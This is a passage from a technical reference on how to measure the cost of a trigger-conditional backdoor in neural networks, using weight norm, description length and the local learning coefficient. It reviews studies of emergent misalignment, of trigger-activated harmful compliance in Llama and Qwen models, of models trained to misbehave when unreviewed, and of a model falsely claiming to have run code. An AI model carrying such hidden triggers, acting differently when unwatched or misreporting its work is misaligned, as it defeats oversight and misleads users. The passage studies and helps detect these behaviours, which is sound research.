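*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) challenges the description of the result as general. Li and colleagues measured how far 822 test prompts were from the training data in the original model's internal activity, then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. These figures probably overstate the correlation, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts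 and used the layer with the strongest correlation. But the pattern appeared in many layers, and it resembles the graded policy in the 64-bit example more than the always-on one. If the "general" model is graded, the experiment compares a sharp condition with a blurred one and doesn't isolate the effect of having a condition.

Li and colleagues also dispute Soligo and colleagues' finding that misalignment has one shared direction inside these models across several datasets. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but the directions learned from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. Converting training data from advice to code, or the reverse, with its content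 unchanged, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. An efficiency advantage measured on medical advice may therefore not hold for data in another format.

Surface features can also distort experiments in which a model trains on one dataset after another. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated training on good and bad financial advice. At first, a model seemed to recover after 40 good examples and then resist becoming misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the apparent resistance disappeared once the lengths matched. Soligo and colleagues' reversion result is less exposed to this problem, because the bad medical data stayed the same throughout and only the penalty changed.

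How hard the narrow policy is to learn depends on what else is in the data. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when the insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when a prompt asked for answers in a code template. A small amount of contrasting data was enough to teach that condition, whereas a much larger amount failed to confine the bad medical advice. Chat and code differ in format as well as topic, which may make the condition easier to learn.

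Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, selected ordinary examples that misaligned models predict much worse than aligned ones do, and mixed them into the narrow data. This largely prevented general misalignment while still letting the models learn the narrow behaviour. They also tried a KL penalty, but computed it on the narrow training data, so it suppressed the narrow behaviour too. Soligo and colleagues avoided this by computing theirs on other domains.

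All these comparisons rely on a rate of misaligned answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that individual behaviours can shift substantially even when that rate is low. The rate also depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions. A score of 0% on the general questions therefore doesn't guarantee that the narrow model changed only in medicine.

### Rare triggers and other parameterisations

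Training data for a typical backdoor consist mostly of clean examples, so a rare trigger is very different from a topic that runs through all the training data. In the 64-bit example, the always-on policy saves 18.5 units of squared norm but adds 1 nat of loss for every clean example, so unless weight decay is very strong, even a small share of clean data favours the conditional policy. We can therefore infer little from the medical result about how readily a model learns a backdoor like Gaperon's. To measure the gate's effect on loss for such a backdoor, researchers could train a triggered model and an otherwise identical always-on model, scale both updates to the same norms, and compare their losses on triggered inputs. No one seems to have published this comparison.

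The norm also depends on how the update is parameterized. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes the rescaling used in the 64-bit example as a general symmetry, which means that part of the loss surface's geometry comes from the parameterization. The two matrices of a LoRA adapter can be rescaled in the same way. A steering vector can't, because it has only one factor, so the agreement across all three pairs suggests that this ambiguity did not produce the result.

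The norm needed to build a gate depends more on which features the network already has at that point. If an earlier layer of the 64-bit network computed "all eight bits are 1", the conditional policy would need a squared norm of only 2.8, the same as the always-on policy. Consistent with this, Soligo and colleagues found that training an adapter in layer 29, 30 or 31 instead of layer 24 could produce a narrow solution rather than a general one, although the model then gave little bad medical advice.

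## Description length of the weights

The description length of a policy's weights is the number of bits a sender would have to transmit for a receiver to rebuild the policy to a stated accuracy. It measures how much information it takes to specify the weights, whereas the norm measures how large they are. The cost of a condition is the description length of a model with the condition minus that of a model without it. Four different quantities are called "description length", and they can give very different costs for the same gate.

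### Four kinds of description length

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (2026) applies this measure to the weights of neural networks. No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the programming language changes the length by at most a constant, roughly the size of an interpreter for one language written in the other. That constant hardly matters for a very long string, but it can easily exceed the few dozen bits that a simple gate might need.

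A *two-part code* sends the model first and then the data. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, trace it to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen, which introduced the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of it. The total length is

L(θ) − log₂ Q(data | θ)

where L(θ) is the number of bits used for the weights θ and the other term is the model's log-loss on the data, in bits. Sending the weights more precisely makes the first term larger and usually makes the second smaller. The designer of the code chooses L, so two reasonable codes can give the same weights different lengths.

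A *prequential code* transmits the training labels without sending the network's weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a sender and a receiver who share the same starting network, training procedure and inputs. The sender transmits the first label, coded using the network's current predictions. Both train on that example, then repeat the process with the next. The total code length is the sum of the network's losses on each example, measured before training on it. By the end, the receiver has all the labels and the same trained network as the sender.

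Much of that message describes labels that even the trained network can't predict, so we have to subtract this part to find the length of the model. Yang and colleagues subtract the final network's loss on the training data and call the remainder the regret. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the network's loss on the same number of new examples. The choice matters when the payload is gibberish. For example, 400 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry about 6,200 bits. A network that memorised them would have a low training loss, so the regret would count those bits as part of the model. Donoway and colleagues' measure would not, because the network still couldn't predict new gibberish.

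*Practical compression* starts from a trained network and makes it smaller until its loss rises by a chosen amount ε. Methods include quantising the weights (rounding them to a small number of allowed values), factorising them into smaller matrices and pruning them. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compressed Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. For quantisation, they recorded the smallest number of allowed values that kept the rise in loss within ε. Like a circuit size, this result is only an upper bound. They also proved a theorem that links two-part code length to the local learning coefficient.

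### Coding the 64-bit example

Suppose the sender and receiver have agreed that the network's single unit fires when a certain set of inputs are all 1. To specify the conditional policy, the sender has to say which inputs are in the set and how large the payload is. Naming eight of the 64 inputs takes

log₂ C(64,8) = log₂ 4,426,165,368 ≈ 32.0 bits

The payload takes only 4 bits, enough to specify one of sixteen values from 0.25 to 4 in steps of 0.25. The closest value to √2 is 1.5, and using it adds less than 0.004 nats of loss per triggered example. The conditional policy therefore takes 36 bits and the always-on policy takes 4, so the gate accounts for 32.

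If the receiver doesn't know how many inputs are in the set, the sender also has to send that number, which is from 0 to 64 and takes about 6 bits. The always-on policy is then the case where the set is empty, and it needs the same 6 bits, so the difference is still 32 bits.

Other codes give other answers for the same three policies:

| Code | Benign | Always-on | Conditional | Gate (conditional minus always-on) |
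|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 66 parameters as standard 32-bit numbers | 2,112 bits | 2,112 | 2,112 | 0 |
| All 66 parameters quantised as coarsely as an exact fit allows | 0 | 105 | 258 | 153 |
| Trigger inputs and payload size | 0 | 4 | 36 | 32 |
| One of 1,024 existing features, and payload size | 0 | 4 | 14 | 10 |

These lengths exclude the bit or two needed to indicate which kind of policy follows, and the bits needed to specify the spacing of the quantised values. The first code doesn't measure the gate because it uses the same number of bits for any set of weights. Quantisation overstates the bits the gate adds almost fivefold. The bias in the conditional network has to be at least seven times as large as each input weight, so the code needs 15 allowed values (from −7 to 7 steps). It uses enough bits to distinguish all 15 at every parameter, including the 56 that are zero. The always-on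 network needs only three allowed values.

All of this assumes that the receiver's copy must be accurate on both triggered and clean inputs. If it only has to match the original on clean inputs, the sender can transmit the benign policy for 0 bits, with neither gate nor payload. If it only has to match on triggered inputs, the always-on policy is enough. Averaging the loss over a mixed test set doesn't solve the problem. Donoway and colleagues point out that a rule that lowers the loss by Δ on a fraction π of inputs lowers the average by only πΔ. If one test input in 1,000 contains the trigger, dropping the payload in the 64-bit example raises the average loss by 0.001 nats. Urdshals and colleagues allowed a rise of 0.5 in their main experiments. That was reasonable for comparing whole models, but a compressed model could lose a rare conditional behaviour entirely and stay well within that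 limit.

With a two-part code, the training data determine whether the gate shortens the total code. The conditional policy takes 36 more bits to describe than the benign policy, but the benign policy needs about 1.4 extra bits to encode each triggered example, so the conditional policy gives the shorter code after about 25 triggered examples. It gives a shorter code than the always-on policy after about 20 clean examples. With no triggered examples, the benign policy's code is 36 bits shorter than the conditional policy's, although the two have the same loss.

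The gate may take more bits to encode than it saves, even with a substantial number of poisoned examples. In the earlier case of 250 poisoned examples among a million clean inputs with chance triggers, fitting the poisoned examples saves only 15 nats, or about 22 bits. Encoding the gate alone takes 32 bits, so the shortest two-part code leaves it out.

### From a learning curve to bits

Researchers can use a prequential code to express the result of a poisoning experiment in bits. They would record the loss on each poisoned example just before the network trains on it, subtract from each the final loss on new triggered examples, sum the differences and convert the total from nats to bits.

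In the made-up case below, one network learns a payload that follows a trigger, with 100 clean examples mixed in. An identical network learns the same payload on 100 inputs without a trigger and sees no clean examples. Both end with a loss of 0.2 nats on new payload examples.

| Payload examples | Average loss before training on them, conditional | Average loss before training on them, always-on |
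|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 8.0 nats | 8.0 nats |
| 21–40 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 41–60 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 61–80 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 81–100 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The conditional total is 20 × (7.8 + 4.8 + 1.8 + 0.4) = 296 nats, or 427 bits. The always-on total is 20 × (7.8 + 2.8 + 0.2) = 216 nats, or 312 bits. The difference is 115 bits, not counting the loss on the clean examples. If the payload leaks onto them early in training and adds 20 nats (29 bits) to their total loss, the gate takes 144 bits.

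Two policies with the same poisoning dose can have different description lengths, because the dose depends only on where such a curve crosses a threshold, while the length in bits depends on the whole area between the curve and its final level. Most poisoning experiments report attack success rates, which can't be converted into bits without the underlying probabilities.

The 144 bits also depend on the training procedure, since a slow learner uses more bits before it finds the rule. In the 64-bit example, a learner could apply Bayes' rule to all 4.4 billion possible triggers and all 16 payload sizes, treating them as equally likely at first. It would use at most 36 bits more than a learner given the policy from the start. A network that predicted 0 on its first 60 triggered examples before learning the rule would use about 87 bits.

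A prequential length can also be shorter than 32 bits, because the receiver already has the inputs. If the receiver knows that an input with 36 ones contains the trigger, only about 30 million of the 4.4 billion triggers remain possible. That removes about 7 bits of uncertainty, while predicting 0 for the input's label adds only about 1.4 bits to the message. Donoway and colleagues make the general point that one example can remove far more bits of uncertainty about a rule than its label alone could carry.

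Yang and colleagues prove that the average regret is at least the average description length of the trained weights, where weights have a short description if the training procedure often produces them from the same inputs. The proof requires the network to fit its training labels almost perfectly, but not to memorise them so completely that the weights reveal the labels. Across 540 image classifiers, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss, so it seems to track something real about the models. But to measure a gate, we would have to subtract one upper bound from another, so the result could be higher or lower than the gate's true description length.

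### Compression tests of backdoored models

No published experiment seems to have measured the difference in bits between a conditional policy and either baseline. The closest experiments compress a backdoored model, or the update that installed the backdoor, and test triggered and clean behaviour separately.

Quantising the whole model often leaves the backdoor in place. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested vision-language models with backdoors edited into their weights, and found that 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation either left the backdoor intact or ruined the model's behaviour on clean inputs. The unedited models still worked at both precisions, so where quantisation ruined clean behaviour, the edit had made that behaviour depend on more precise weights. Testing only triggered inputs would miss this added requirement.

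Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, quantised two ResNet-18 image classifiers they had trained to respond to a small white square. With 8-bit weights, neither clean accuracy nor attack success rate changed. With 4-bit weights, the road-sign classifier barely changed, but the everyday-object classifier's clean accuracy fell from 90.8% to 52.7%, while its attack success rate fell only from 99.8% to 91.0%. The backdoor seems to have needed less precision than the ordinary task. However, the damaged classifier, like the sparsest edit of ResNet-18, may give the target label to many clean images, and the published figures don't rule this out.

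The most direct test is older. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, compressed only the update and left the original chat model at full precision. For each weight, they kept the direction in which fine-tuning had moved it, which takes one bit, and replaced the size of the change with a shared scale factor. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when three nonsense words followed them. The table gives the results after five passes through the poisoned data, with accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, as the measure of ordinary ability:

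| Model | Harmful answers with trigger | Harmful answers without trigger | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 47% → 0% | 9% → 0% | 64.3% → 59.2% |
| Llama-2-13b | 65% → 1% | 5% → 0% | 68.3% → 59.4% |
| Mistral-7b | 66% → 64% | 53% → 44% | 50.3% → 48.5% |
| Qwen2-7b | 76% → 16% | 84% → 20% | 64.3% → 63.8% |

Initially, only the two Llama models gave harmful answers much more often with the trigger than without it. Qwen gave them more often without the trigger, and Mistral gave them more than half the time either way. We can therefore learn little from the Qwen and Mistral rows about how much a condition adds to the description length of the weights.

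In Llama-2-7b, compression removed the backdoor but kept about two thirds of fine-tuning's improvement in TriviaQA accuracy over the original model's 48.2%. The compressed update had plenty of bits for the backdoor. At one bit per weight, it had almost seven billion, while the gate in the 64-bit example takes 32. But it spread them evenly over all the weights and lost the differences in size that the backdoor presumably relied on. A code that kept a few important changes exactly and dropped the rest might have preserved the backdoor in far less space.

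When Liu and colleagues quantised the whole fine-tuned Llama-2-7b model to 8 bits instead, the triggered rate stayed at 47%. They also varied the precision of the update from 1 to 8 bits in Llama-2-13b. At 2 or 3 bits, the model's TriviaQA accuracy was close to its uncompressed level, but the attack success rates had risen only slightly. Ordinary ability returned at a lower precision than the backdoor did, which is the reverse of Pandey and Ye's result for everyday objects. This is probably because Pandey and Ye's quantisation damaged everything the network had learned, whereas Liu and colleagues quantised only the update in this experiment, and most of Llama's ordinary ability was in the original weights.

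These tests could at best give upper bounds. A later result from Khilar suggests a rough lower bound. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, a fixed calculation on the fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model, ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the vocabulary. The two models each have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If any token could have been part of the trigger, picking out one of four trigger tokens takes about 14 bits, so the weights must hold at least that much information about the trigger. The full update could hold far more, and a realistic attacker's choice of words is more predictable than this assumes.

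### What the receiver already has

The main objection to using description length is that it depends on the reference model, the network the receiver already has. In the last row of the earlier table, that network already computes 1,024 features, one of which is "all eight bits are 1". Describing the gate then takes only the 10 bits needed to identify that feature, instead of 32. The trigger is the same in both rows, so neither figure measures the complexity of the trigger by itself.

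Pretrained language models already represent a huge number of features, so a trigger-conditional behaviour can require few new parameters. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a single steering vector of a few thousand numbers to make Gemma 3 12B choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. They added the same vector at the last position of every prompt, so, like the steering vector for medical advice, it can't contain a gate. The model still chose correctly on nearly 100% of new prompts of the kind used in training. Their preliminary evidence suggests that the vector changes what the last position attends to, so that existing attention heads pick up the trigger when it is present.

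For fine-tuning, we want this dependence, because fine-tuning starts from the old network and only has to supply what is missing. The relevant quantity is the *conditional description length*, the number of bits needed to specify the new network to someone who already has the old one. If the old network already represents "this question is about medicine", a measure that counted the bits for that concept again would overstate what fine-tuning has to add.

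Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, provide evidence that the starting network matters in this way. They trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave, each in a different way, when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack could not distinguish these models from controls without the hidden behaviour. They then fine-tuned all the models, including the controls, on 450 examples of the misbehaviour without the trigger, updating only a random 5% of the parameters. Each model with the hidden behaviour learned to misbehave generally to a greater degree than its control. The difference narrowed when they trained too many parameters, and neither model learned anything when they trained too few.

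The 64-bit example has a similar asymmetry. Someone with the benign network needs 4 bits to specify the always-on policy, because the payload size is missing, while someone with the conditional network needs only an instruction to ignore the gate.

The same pattern appeared in behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but an extensive search had found no prompts that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's parameters trainable, it reached 64% of the full fine-tuning score for the false claims and 0% for the other two behaviours. Kane and colleagues' test shows that two networks with nearly the same visible behaviour can be at very different distances from a third policy. It doesn't give the length of a gate, because it counts trainable parameters instead of bits and measures how easily the payload spreads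 beyond its trigger.

A reference model can give short codes to only a limited number of triggers. In any code that a receiver can decode without ambiguity, at most 1,024 messages can be 10 bits long or shorter. All but a tiny fraction of the 4.4 billion possible eight-bit triggers must therefore take more than 10 bits, whatever the receiver already has. A pretrained network can allow short descriptions of common topics, languages and writing styles, but not of most arbitrary strings.

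For a network trained from scratch, the reference is the untrained network, so the conditional length includes any concept that the trigger relies on. The gate may still add little to the total. If learning to recognise medical questions already improves performance on the clean data, the benign policy's description includes that concept too, and the conditional policy's description is longer only by the pointer to it and the payload.

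## The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how precisely a network's weights must be specified for the network to keep working. If it still works after small changes to most of its weights, a rough description of them is enough, and this takes fewer bits than exact values would. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted it to individual trained networks in *The Local Learning Coefficient*.

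### From a volume to an exponent

Take trained weights w\* at a local minimum of the loss L, and draw a small ball around them. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the weights inside the ball whose loss is less than L(w\*) + ε. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is the LLC, and m is a whole number, the multiplicity.

With a single weight w and a loss of w², the loss is within the tolerance ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 16 shrinks the first interval to a quarter of its length but the second only to half. The flatter minimum has the lower LLC because keeping the loss within the tolerance requires less precision in w.

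When the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, the LLCs of those terms add. A loss of w₁² + w₂² has λ = 1, and a third weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing. If each of d weights contributes such a quadratic term, λ = d/2, the highest value possible at an ordinary minimum. Neural networks fall below this value because many changes to their weights cancel out or do nothing. The multiplicity m is above 1 only when several directions tie for the flattest. For example, a loss of w₁²w₂² is zero along both axes, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

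Picking out the good region from the ball takes log₂(ball volume / V(ε)) bits. When the tolerance ε is already small, halving it adds about λ bits, where λ is the LLC.

Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves the LLC the same, so the rescaling that more than tripled the 64-bit network's squared norm doesn't affect it. The LLC does, however, depend on the data distribution, because the loss is an average over the data.

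### The gate in the 64-bit example

At the conditional solution, the unit receives 0.5 on triggered inputs and −0.5 or less on clean ones. Small changes to the weights leave it switched off on every clean input, so the clean loss stays exactly at its minimum. On a triggered input, the output is

a × (s + the sum of the unused weights whose bits are 1)

where s is the sum of the eight trigger weights and the bias. This has to equal √2 whatever the other 56 bits are, so a × s must equal √2 and each of the 56 unused weights must be 0. These are 57 independent conditions, and the loss rises quadratically when the weights violate any of them, so λ = 57/2 = 28.5. The eight trigger weights, the bias and the output weight have only one condition to satisfy between them, which leaves nine directions free.

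| Inputs in the architecture | Data in the loss | Policy | Conditions on the weights | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 | Clean and triggered | Conditional | 57 | 28.5 |
| The 8 trigger inputs only | Clean and triggered | Conditional | 1 | 0.5 |
| All 64 | Clean only | Conditional | 0 | 0 |
| All 64 | Clean only | Benign | 0 | 0 |
| All 64 | Triggered only | Conditional | 57 | 28.5 |
| All 64 | Triggered only | Always-on | 57 | 28.5 |

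Nearly all of the 28.5 comes from ignoring irrelevant inputs. Detecting the eight bits and producing a payload of the right size account for 0.5.

On clean data, the gate adds nothing to the LLC. The unit is off on every clean input in the conditional network, and it stays off for a fixed share of the weight settings around the all-zero benign network. In both cases the volume of good weights stops shrinking as ε falls, so the LLC is 0. An auditor with only clean inputs therefore couldn't detect the gate from the LLC, even by calculating it exactly.

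On triggered inputs, an always-on network has to ignore the same 56 bits as the conditional network, so the gate again adds nothing to the LLC. If we instead score each policy against its own outputs on a mixture of clean and triggered inputs, the gate's contribution is negative. An always-on unit responds to every input, so all 64 input weights must be 0 and the bias times the output weight must be √2. These 65 conditions give an LLC of 32.5, four more than the conditional network's. The conditional network has the lower LLC because its unit is off on most inputs, so small errors in the unit's weights have less effect.

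A longer trigger also lowers the LLC, because it leaves fewer inputs for the network to ignore. With k trigger bits, λ = (65 − k)/2, so a 32-bit trigger has an LLC of 16.5, even though specifying which inputs it uses takes about 61 bits, compared with 32 for an 8-bit trigger. The LLC measures how precisely the weights must be set once the network has found a solution. It doesn't measure how many other triggers the network might have had.

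### From the exponent to a code length

Urdshals and colleagues prove that the LLC governs the length of a certain two-part code. Their sender divides the distributions that a network can represent into cells and sends the cell closest to the best fit, followed by the data. A cell that takes up a large share of the weight space gets a short code. With n data points, the best width for a cell is a tolerance of about 1/n, since a finer grid would make the first part longer without saving anything on the second. The redundancy, meaning the excess over a code built from the true distribution, is then

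λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

where O(1) stands for terms that stay bounded as n grows. Here λ is the learning coefficient of the true distribution, which is the lowest LLC among the weights that fit it perfectly. The theorem assumes independent data points and a network that can represent the true distribution exactly. Urdshals and colleagues call the first assumption a severe weakness for language, though treating each long chunk of text as one data point makes it more reasonable for pretraining.

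In the 64-bit example, specifying the conditional policy to within 0.001 nats on triggered inputs takes about 28.5 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 284 bits, excluding constants. This is close to the quantised code's 258 bits and far more than the 32 bits needed to identify the trigger's inputs. A volume-based code has no built-in assumption that most weights are exactly 0, so it uses nearly all of its bits to specify that 56 of them are very small.

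### Why the dose could be a count

The LLC may explain why the poisoning dose would depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. This explanation is a heuristic argument made in this reference, not a published theorem.

Suppose that M of the n training examples contain the trigger and the payload, and that the conditional policy predicts each of them Δ nats better than the benign policy does. Learning the payload then saves MΔ nats in total. Against this, we have to set the loss of volume. Clean examples put no constraint on the weights near the conditional solution in the 64-bit network, so only the poisoned ones count. Weights fit them about as well as the best weights do if the excess loss, summed over all M, stays below about 1 nat. That is a tolerance of 1/M per poisoned example, and the volume of weights within it is proportional to M^(−λ). The negative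 logarithm of this volume is λ ln M plus a constant. The benign policy, with its unit switched off, loses no volume as M grows. A learner that trades fit against volume will therefore prefer the conditional policy when

MΔ > λ ln M

The size of the dataset, n, has dropped out. With λ = 28.5 and Δ = 1, the two sides are equal at about 140 poisoned examples. (The inequality also holds at M = 1, where ln M is 0, but the approximation means nothing for so few examples.)

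The constants matter. If we draw the weights from independent standard normal distributions before training, keeping the 56 unused weights small enough takes another 19 nats, which raises the break-even point to about 165 triggered examples. The two-part code that listed the trigger's inputs broke even after about 25 because it specified far less.

If clean examples also constrained the gate, the volume would shrink with n as well, and the dose would grow roughly with ln n. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples would raise the dose by up to two thirds, whereas the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning runs gives a rise of about 17%.

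None of this yields the figure of 250 documents, because nobody has measured λ or Δ for those backdoors, and plausible values vary widely. If learning the gibberish payload saved 1,000 nats per document, 250 documents would offset a λ of about 45,000. At 100 nats per document, they would offset only 4,500. A constant dose across model sizes also requires λ to stay roughly constant. In the 64-bit example, each additional unused input adds 0.5 to λ, so a larger network would need a higher dose unless it could reuse features that already ignore the irrelevant parts of the input.

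The argument also treats training as Bayesian inference, in which the probability of ending up with a policy depends on both its fit and the volume of weights that produce it. Among solutions with equal loss, this inference favours the one with the lower LLC, which *Patterning* (2026) describes as the principle of internal model selection. Lau and colleagues suspect that ordinary training behaves similarly but note that the proof covers only the Bayesian case. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think real training probably does not sample from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over weights that this inference produces. They find a weaker claim more reasonable, that volume determines which of several separate low-loss regions training reaches but not where it ends up within that region. The weaker claim is enough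 for the heuristic, which compares two regions.

### Estimating the LLC by noisy sampling

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander around w\* and record how much the loss rises on average. Their sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, repeats the update

change in w = −(η/2) × [nβ × (gradient of the batch loss) + γ(w − w\*)] + noise of variance η

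The gradient pushes the weights downhill, the term with γ pulls them back towards w\*, and the noise keeps them moving. With a small step size η and enough steps, the weights should approach a distribution proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²). The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss along the path − loss at w\*)

The one-weight cases show why this works. With a loss of w² and a negligible γ, the sampled weights follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ). The average rise in loss is therefore 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. The same calculation for w⁴ gives 1/4. In the conditional 64-bit network, each of the 57 conditions contributes 1/2.

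The temperature, 1/β, sets how far up the sides of the basin the weights can move. The theoretically recommended value is β = 1/ln n, but *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) notes that other values are often more convenient because the sampler behaves better. In principle, the factor nβ cancels the effect of the temperature, but only if the loss keeps the same shape at every height.

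The step size matters most in practice, according to Lau and colleagues. If it is too small, the sampler doesn't have time to spread out and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the weights diverge. To check the size of these errors, they recommend using an acceptance probability, a diagnostic from a related sampler, and aiming for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. They also discard the early part of the path, before the loss levels off, which was the first 90% in their main experiments.

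The localisation strength γ keeps the sampler near the network we want to measure. With a weak pull, the weights can drift into a region of lower loss and produce a negative estimate. A strong pull can outweigh the gradient, so that the samples reflect the pull instead of the loss. It also reintroduces some dependence on how the network is parameterised, because rescaling the weights changes their distance from w\*. Lau and colleagues recommend values of γ between 1 and 10 when the sampler does not work properly.

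Checking the estimator requires networks whose true LLC is known. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), the only exact method, a technique from algebraic geometry, is intractable in general. Deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear units, are an exception because a formula gives their learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues' estimates matched this formula closely in networks of up to 100 million parameters. Other exact results cover much smaller cases, such as the two-parameter models in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026). For ordinary three-layer networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper bounds.

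When the true LLC is unknown, researchers check whether the estimate moves in the expected direction. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 image classifiers with various learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values. Settings that usually favour simpler solutions led to higher test accuracy and lower LLC estimates, even though the training loss was close to zero in most runs.

### Quantised language models

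Urdshals and colleagues also derive a rough link between the LLC and quantisation. If a network has d weights, the number of bits needed per weight to keep the rise in loss below ε is about

(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

They tested this with their quantised Pythia models, estimating the LLC at checkpoints from different stages of training. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, the smallest number of quantisation levels that kept the loss within their limit rose linearly with the LLC, with an R² (the share of variation a straight line accounts for) of at least 0.98. Factorising the weight matrices gave a looser relationship, which flattened late in training for the largest model.

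The fit is impressive, but it doesn't confirm the formula. Under the formula, the number of *bits* is linear in the LLC, whereas the straight lines show the number of levels, whose logarithm is the number of bits. Over a narrow range, the two relationships would look much the same. The LLC and the number of levels also both rise during training, and plotting the number of levels against the training step gives similar curves. Anything else that grew steadily during training might have fitted about as well.

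A bigger problem is the size of the LLC estimates, which were in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights. Taken literally, the formula would then allow far less than a millionth of a bit per weight in the largest model. Urdshals and colleagues list such unrealistic values among the method's serious problems and treat the estimates as meaningful mainly for comparing checkpoints of one model under fixed settings.

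The Pythia experiments used nβ = 30 and γ = 300. These settings would fail to detect the gate when the trigger is rare. For the conditional 64-bit network, with 250 poisoned examples per million, they would give an estimate below 0.1 instead of 28.5. The poisoned examples contribute so little to the average loss that the pull towards w\*, rather than the loss, would determine where the sampler goes.

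### Scores for single inputs

One way around this dilution is to record the loss on each input separately while the sampler runs on the whole dataset. *Interpreting Complexity*, a forum post, introduces the resulting score as the per-sample LLC:

score of x = nβ × (average loss on x along the path − loss on x at w\*)

The ordinary estimate is the average of these scores over the dataset. In the 64-bit network, clean inputs score 0 under ideal sampling, so the whole estimate of 28.5 must come from triggered inputs. Their average score therefore rises as they become rarer, from 285 when they are 10% of the data to 2,850 when they are 1%.

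The post first tests the score on a small classifier of MNIST digits with 10% of the training labels deliberately wrong. The network had to memorise the mislabelled images individually, and they scored much higher than the correctly labelled ones. A linear regression on each image's loss at every step classified images as mislabelled or normal with an accuracy above 0.95, and 96% of the images it flagged were mislabelled. If the test kept the 10% share, calling every image normal would have had an accuracy of 0.90, so the 96% precision is more informative than the accuracy. In a classifier trained on correct labels, the high-scoring images were misshapen or ambiguous digits, and the score had no visible correlation with the loss at w\*.

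The second test is closer to a backdoor. A GPT-Neo language model fine-tuned on simple children's stories had memorised a few "trojan" sequences, each with a distinctive opening phrase followed by an unusual continuation. The four published trojans scored between 270 and 364, while the seven ordinary stories shown beside them scored 217 or less. The loss before sampling did not separate the two groups.

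Four fixed sequences are weak evidence about gates, since the model could memorise each one without learning a rule that attaches a payload to any prompt containing the trigger. The payload may also explain much of the score. The three highest-scoring trojans continued with a repeated word, a string of binary digits or a block of encoded text, while the lowest-scoring one continued in plain English. According to the post, simpler gradient-based methods can also work for trojans this obvious.

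Computing a per-sample score also requires already having the input. This suits a monitor that screens prompts as they arrive, and *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* had earlier suggested using LLC estimates for anomaly detection. It doesn't help an auditor searching for an unknown trigger.

### Objections to the measure

Joar Skalse, a critic of singular learning theory, objected that a bias towards low LLC can't by itself explain why neural networks prefer simple functions, because the LLC counts as simple whatever the architecture makes easy. Lau and colleagues accept this and give an extreme case with a single weight:

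f(x) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

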